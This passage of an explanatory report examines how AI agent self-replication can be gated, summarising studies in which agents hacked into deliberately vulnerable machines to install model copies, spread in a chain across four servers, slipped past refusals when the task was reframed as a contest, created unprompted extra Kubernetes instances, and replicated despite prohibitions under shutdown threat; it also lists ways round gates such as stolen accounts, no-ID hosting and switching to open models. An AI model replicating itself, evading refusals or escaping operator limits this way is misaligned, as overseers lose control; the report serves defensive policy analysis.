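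Laws and colleagues ran their test servers as isolated containers on a single computer. This was enough to compare the speed of their designs, but provides no evidence about how independently the replicas would fail in practice. Using different software, administrators and hosting companies would make failures more independent, but would cost more and give the owner more software to keep secure.

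### Concentration of power

A service that can permit or stop every agent gives its operator power over everyone who relies on agents. The operator could delay a competitor's requests, shut down a critic's agents or demand payment for approval. A government could order the operator to do the same. None of this requires a break-in, and neither an offline key nor a threshold signature prevents it if the keyholders agree to it.

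In SAGA, users can deactivate only their own agents, but a compromised Provider can keep a user out of the system altogether. According to Laws and colleagues, the exclusion may be permanent, because each person can have only one account and a corrupted registration may occupy it.

People who depend on a central operator may also depend on it for information about its failures. In the Storm-0558 case, only Microsoft could identify most of the victims, and customers relied for months on its mistaken explanation of the theft.

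One way to limit abuse is to let the service approve new copies but not stop existing ones. It could also publish its rules and a reason for each refusal, and an outside body could hear appeals. However, a service that can't stop existing copies is less useful in an emergency, when the owner may want to stop every copy within seconds.

Another option is to divide the signing power among organisations with different interests. If a company, a university and a regulator must all approve an order to stop every agent, none of them can issue it alone. This still concentrates power in whoever chooses the signers, and organisations in one country may all have to obey the same court.

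Each organisation could also run a service for its own agents. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for agents that work across organisations, requires that trust between organisations not depend on a common authority above them. An organisation could then reject an outside agent but could not stop it elsewhere. Syros and colleagues expect that SAGA could also support several Providers, but the protocols for connecting them do not exist yet.

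*NostrAgent* (2026) describes an identity system with no outside registration authority. An agent's operator controls its identity and can replace its keys without losing the reputation the agent has built up with other agents. Each identity costs something, so it is expensive to create many false ones that vouch for each other.

These designs reduce any one operator's power, but they also give up the central count, so nobody has the authority to limit the total number of copies. Charging for each identity discourages copying but doesn't cap it. At one dollar each, 10,000 identities cost $10,000, which a well-funded attacker can easily afford.

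The case for a central service is strongest inside one organisation. The organisation already controls its own machines and agents, so the service adds little to its power, and a failure affects mainly its own systems. A single service for all agents could enforce a worldwide cap on the machines that obey it, but one theft, one dishonest operator or one government order could affect all of those machines.

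## Copies that do not need the service

However well its owner protects the keys, an authorisation service can stop only the copies that need something from it.

How much a gate can still do depends on whether the agent is compliant, faulty or hostile. A compliant agent works as its author intended and stops when the service refuses. A faulty agent copies itself by mistake because of a bug, damaged code or a misread instruction, as happened with the worm at Xerox PARC, but it does not try to get around the gate. A hostile agent looks for ways to copy itself despite a refusal. Someone may have built or altered it for that purpose, or it may be ignoring the refusal so that it can finish a task.

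| What the service withholds | Compliant agent | Faulty agent | Hostile agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission that the agent itself checks | Stops | Stops only if the fault leaves the check intact | Continues |
| Permission that the receiving machine checks | Stops | Stops | Needs a machine that makes no check, or a way to break in |
| A credential for other services | Stops | The copy runs but cannot use those services | The copy runs, and may use a stolen or shared credential |
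| The copying routine | Stops | Usually stops | Writes a new routine |
| The model, or the key to its weights | Stops | Stops | Has to steal the weights or use another model |

Any of these measures is enough for a compliant agent. A faulty agent needs a check outside its own code. Withholding the model is the strongest measure against a hostile agent, but it works only if the agent has no adequate substitute.

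### Tests in which researchers told agents to replicate

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, believe they are the first to show an AI model breaking into another machine and installing a complete working copy of itself there. The researchers, at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, instructed each agent to do exactly that. The agent had to enter a target machine and install a model, the software that turns the model into an agent, and its instructions. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. The table shows some of the results for the first target:

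| Model | Successes in runs without a refusal | Success rate | Further runs refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 of 47 | 19% | 77 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 | 33% | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 of 36 | 6% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 36 | 81% | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 47 | 0% | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 of 36 | 33% | 46 |

If refusals count as failures, GPT-5.4 drops to 15% and Qwen3.5-122B to 7%. But the refusals were inconsistent, and the researchers could often avoid them by describing the task as a hacking contest or a safety test.

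Only the Qwen models copied themselves. Claude and GPT run on their developers' servers and have no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. The 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore measures how well it can install another developer's model.

The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave one instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on the first. The model copied itself to the second machine, that copy made another on the third, and the third made one on the fourth. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and the researchers then ended the experiment.

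This was a single demonstration. In a separate series, the researchers started each step themselves, using the larger Qwen3.5-122B. The model succeeded in 19% of runs at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third, not counting refusals. With only one attempt at each step, the chance of completing all three would be about one in a thousand (0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06), but a hostile agent could try again after a failure.

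The targets were deliberately vulnerable, each with one easily exploited flaw and none of the defences a company would normally install. The researchers also told the agents which machine to attack and made sure it had suitable GPUs. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding machines that are reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has measured similar abilities. According to Air and colleagues, the success rate in its replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, and the institute reported no spontaneous attempts to replicate. Its RepliBench test suite covers obtaining resources, getting model weights out, installing them on new machines and continuing to run. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of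 the suite's 20 kinds of task.

RepliBench scores these tasks separately, so its results do not give the chance of a complete replication. If an agent had a 60% chance of completing each of four independent stages, it would complete all four 13% of the time.

### Tests in which agents had another task

An agent may also copy itself because copying helps it do its job. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a risk report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 21 model variants released in May 2025 or earlier. Each agent ran as a service on a group of machines managed by Kubernetes. The researchers told the agent to keep the service available and warned that a shortage of resources might lead to cuts, but they did not tell it to copy itself.

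During the test, an automatic process kept shutting down instances of the service. The agent could start replacements in the same set, where the process would shut them down too, or it could create a separate set that the process did not touch. Only the second method completed the task.

Eighteen of the 21 variants started new instances in at least some runs, and six did so in every run. But only seven completed the task by creating a separate set of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this most often, in 70% of runs.

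Liu and colleagues describe some of this behaviour as driven by survival. It can be explained without a survival drive, because the agents had been told to keep the service running and starting more instances was an obvious way to do that. The test does show that an agent given an ordinary task can copy itself without being asked to.

Many agents also made more copies than they needed. Claude Sonnet 4 went beyond three instances in 90% of runs, and DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 80%. In one run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet created a new set of instances, misread the continued shrinking of the old set as a sign that it had failed, and created another new set.

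In an earlier test, the agents had to keep a service responsive under heavy load. Liu and colleagues summarise the findings without giving rates. Larger models in the same family were more likely to replicate. Some models created far too many copies, while others kept to the limits. A shortage of resources made some models replicate less. A threat of shutdown could lead agents to replicate even when their instructions prohibited it, so such a prohibition is a weak gate.

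A stronger gate was possible in these tests, because the agents needed permission to start instances and could start them only through Kubernetes. The operator could have withdrawn that permission, required a token for each instance or capped the number of instances. Any of these would have stopped the excess copies, whether the agent was faulty or just started copies too readily. Palisade's agents, by contrast, broke into machines that had no such check.

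### Open weights

Cancelling an account with a model's provider does not stop a copy that runs an open model (one whose weights the developer has published) on its own machine, because nobody can revoke a file that is already there. Each Qwen copy in the Palisade experiment ran this way and needed no outside service after installation.

The size of the weights does not prevent copying. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 16 minutes. A network operator might notice or block such a transfer from the parent, but in some runs the agents instead downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public repository, without the researchers suggesting it. Such a download looks much like an AI developer's ordinary work.

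Developers also cannot rely on an open model to refuse a request to break into a machine, because anyone who has the weights can remove the training that makes it refuse.

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested a worm controlled by an open-weight model. Machines with a suitable GPU ran the model, and copies on weaker machines sent their prompts to those machines. The researchers released the worm 15 times in an isolated network of 33 machines set up with common security flaws. In seven days it copied itself to an average of 20 machines, and its longest line of descent reached seven generations.

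The researchers built this worm to spread, so the experiment shows what a hostile program can do but not what an agent would choose to do. Limits on a hosted model would not help against such a worm. Guan and colleagues note that it had no single point whose removal would stop it, since each captured machine with a GPU could run the model for others.

An agent that uses a hosted model can escape the service by changing models. Claude Opus 4.6 could not copy its own weights, but it could install Qwen with the same instructions and tools. The new agent would probably be less capable, but that might not matter much for a simple task. The agent might also be too weak for the Beijing statement on red lines to cover it.

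If a model's weights are secret, an agent running on it has to steal them before it can run a copy without the service, and the largest models need expensive equipment to run. Keeping the weights secret is most useful when a task requires abilities that open models lack. That protection weakens as open models improve. The open model Qwen3.6-27B had the same success rate as GPT-5.4 in the Palisade test and needed only one data-centre GPU.

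### A network that rents its own servers

A program can also obtain machines lawfully by paying for them. Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026), in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, built EternalSeedBox, a program that distributes freely licensed videos from rented servers. Each copy, or node, has its own Bitcoin wallet. Fixed rules, rather than an AI model, determine when a node replicates.

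A person starts the first node. After that, every node checks its finances every 12 hours:

1. If its server is paid up for less than two days, it sends its money to the richest node it knows and lets the rental expire.
2. If it has less than 30 days left, it buys more time.
3. If it can afford a child and still have enough for itself, it rents another server, installs the program there and gives the child 40% of its remaining Bitcoin.
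4. Otherwise, it does nothing until the next check.

How much money a node must keep depends on an inherited trait called caution. At the starting value of 0.5, the node must keep enough for 90 days. Each child's value differs slightly from its parent's.

The researchers ran the real program in a simulated environment. Payments used a private test version of Bitcoin. An imitation of SporeStack, a company that rents out servers for Bitcoin, took the orders. Containers on one workstation stood in for the servers. A simulated day lasted about 22 seconds.

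In the first run, the network received €10,000 and no further income. It created 33 nodes within 25 simulated days, and the last one expired on day 153. At €98 a month for each server, the money could have run a single node for about 3,060 days, but divided among 33 nodes it covered about 93 days each.

The second run added income and lasted 510 simulated days. The network had 268 births and 190 deaths, and it usually had between 40 and 80 live nodes. The researchers set the income at ten times the rent, partly because the test network lost about half of the payments. They also suspended the income whenever the network reached 60 nodes, because the workstation could not run many more, and resumed it when the number fell below 40.

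These runs show that the program can manage rentals, payments and inheritance without a person. No customer paid for anything, so whether it can earn enough to keep running is untested. Storage on the network cost about ten times the usual commercial price, so it would need customers who value its resistance to removal. No one tried to shut the nodes down.

The network also had two points of control that could serve as gates. SporeStack was its only source of servers, so the company could have stopped all growth by refusing orders. Every node checked one online code repository each minute and installed any change without verifying a signature, so whoever controlled that repository could have stopped every node with one update. Dogariu and Pouwelse plan to replace these automatic updates with voting on changes, which would remove the repository owner's power to stop the network single-handedly.

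### The race between copying and removal

In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) consider AI agents that earn money, pay for their own computing and keep running without their owner. They argue that such agents could appear soon, although none yet meets the full definition. Even a well-funded agent depends at first on one machine or account, and shutting that down stops it. Replicating can remove this weakness. Persistence becomes practical when new copies appear faster than others can remove existing ones, a condition Qu and colleagues write as λ_spawn > λ_takedown.

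Suppose there are 100 copies. Each day they produce new copies equal to 10% of their number, and defenders remove 8%. The population grows by 2% a day and reaches about 181 after 30 days. If defenders remove 12% instead, it shrinks by 2% a day and falls to about 55 over the same period.

Defenders may be able to remove only a fixed number of copies each day, so an early response is important. If they can remove 12 a day, a population of 100 disappears in 19 days. If they start when there are 130 copies, the population gains 13 on the first day and loses only 12. It then grows faster and reaches almost 300 after 30 days.

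A population that copies itself faster than its copies are removed can still die out by bad luck while it is small. In the standard mathematical model, where each copy replicates and disappears at random but at constant rates, the probability that one copy's line dies out is the removal rate divided by the copying rate. With a removal rate of 8% and a copying rate of 10%, this is 80%. For ten independent lines, the chance that all die out is 0.8¹⁰, about 11%.

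A gate can slow the spread of a hostile agent even if the agent can sometimes avoid it. Suppose nine out of ten machines that the copies try require a token, and the copies cannot tell in advance which ones do. The copying rate falls from 10% to 1% a day. If 8% of the copies are removed each day, the population drops from 100 to about 11 in 30 days. If the agents learn to skip the machines that check for a token, the gate slows them much less until they run short of other machines.

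Qu and colleagues argue that central control by cloud companies or governments "affects prevalence, not existence." By their own condition, however, a control that lowers the copying rate below the removal rate will eventually end the population, even though some copies get through at first.

Removal also has to be fast. In the Palisade experiments, one replication took 30 to 60 minutes. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. The number of copies could therefore double many times before anyone noticed, although in practice they would soon run short of suitable machines.

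### Identity checks for cloud accounts

Every copy needs a processor, and most people who want a powerful one rent it. A cloud provider can therefore act as a gate without knowing how the agent works. It could require customers to prove their identity before they rent a server, limit how many servers a new account may start, and investigate accounts that add servers in unusual ways. In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers.

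Identity checks also make removal faster and give investigators a person to question. If a provider knows that one customer pays for 500 servers, it can shut them all down together instead of finding each copy separately.

The burden falls mostly on legitimate customers, who must hand over documents and wait for approval. Providers must store those documents securely, and people without accepted documents may lose access. A company that adds servers to handle a rush of website visitors may look much like a replicating agent.

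An agent can get past the check with a stolen account or with help from a person who has a valid one. It can also look for a provider in a country that does not require identification. SporeStack, for example, advertises that it does not require even an email address. An agent that breaks into someone else's machine avoids the check because the owner has already passed it.

A threshold based on spending would miss small agents. Qwen3.6-27B needs a single GPU, which Air and colleagues estimate costs $1 to $2 an hour, or about $720 to $1,440 for 30 days. Many students and small companies spend that much.

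### Controls on payment

An agent that rents its machines has to keep paying for them, so controlling its access to money can also be a gate. Qu and colleagues say that an agent can support itself only if its expected income at least covers its costs for the model, tools, servers, transactions and failed attempts. Evidence that agents can do this reliably is limited. On a 2025 benchmark of freelance projects, the agents they cite completed only 2.5% to an acceptable standard. They also mention an agent that reportedly earned about $200 in a week from more than 2,000 blog posts. Renting one GPU for a week at $1 to $2 an hour would cost $168 to $336.

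Banks already verify their customers and can freeze accounts. Bitcoin and similar currencies are harder to control, because whoever holds the secret key can spend the money, and no bank can block the wallet. Qu and colleagues suggest that the law could allow courts to freeze or seize an agent's funds. This would be easiest when a company holds the money for the agent. If the agent controls its own wallet, the authorities would have to obtain the key or persuade businesses to refuse its payments.

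If all the copies share one wallet that the developer controls, the developer can stop them from renting anything by withdrawing the balance. Nobody can do this if each copy has its own wallet.

Providers could also make replication more expensive. With €10,000, an agent can rent 102 servers for a month at €98 each. If every new server also required a refundable deposit of €500, the agent could rent only 16. But the deposit would also tie up honest customers' money, and it would not affect an agent that uses stolen machines or someone else's account.

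### Licensed chips

Some proposals would put the gate in the computing hardware. An advanced AI chip would run at full speed only with a licence signed by its manufacturer or a regulator. The licence would work like a lease:

1. The chip contains a secret key of its own and the public key of the licensing authority.
2. The owner requests a licence for that chip and states who will use it and where.
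3. The authority signs a licence that covers a limited period or amount of computing.
4. The chip verifies the signature and counts down the allowance.
5. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until it receives a new licence.

This would cover both rented and privately owned machines, and a thief could not use a stolen chip for long. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so regulators would have less to supervise than if they tried to control every cloud provider or every copy of a program.

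The licensing authority could fail, lose its signing key or abuse its power, like any central authorisation service, but the damage would also reach hospitals, laboratories and companies that have nothing to do with replicating agents. The chips would need protection against owners who have years to tamper with them.

Licences would do little about chips people have already bought. They would also miss small models if the rules covered only advanced data-centre hardware. According to Air and colleagues, the two smaller Qwen models that replicated are small enough to run on powerful consumer graphics cards.

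A licence for a chip also does not show which program is running on the chip. If an agent breaks into a licensed machine and copies itself there, the chip will run the copy just as it runs the owner's programs. To prevent this, the licence would have to name the approved software, and the chip would have to refuse everything else. This rule may suit a company that runs one model on its own servers, but if it applied to every chip, people would need approval for each new program they wrote.

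### What a deploying organisation can limit

An organisation has more control over its agents before they escape than afterwards. Reid and colleagues list limits on computing resources, population and total spending, with human approval as a possible gate. They also recommend using a model that is not capable enough to replicate on its own, although they say finding that threshold is mainly a job for AI developers and safety researchers.

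The strength of these limits depends on who enforces them. Suppose a company gives an agent a payment card with a fixed $500 limit, and a suitable server costs $1.50 an hour. The agent and all its copies can buy at most 333 hours of server time with the card, even if the agent is hostile, because the card issuer refuses further payments. A population cap is similarly strong on machines the company controls. Neither limit applies to a copy that has its own income or runs on a stranger's computer.

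Reid and colleagues conclude that once a self-sustaining population of agents is loose on the open Internet, no party can enforce a shutdown everywhere. A cloud provider can act only on its own machines, and agents that people host themselves may have no verifiable identity to revoke. Stopping the copies would require many operators to act together, but no common body coordinates them, and they have no clear legal protection if they interrupt other people's services. The organisation that first deployed the agent may still be held responsible for what the copies do, even though it can no longer stop them.
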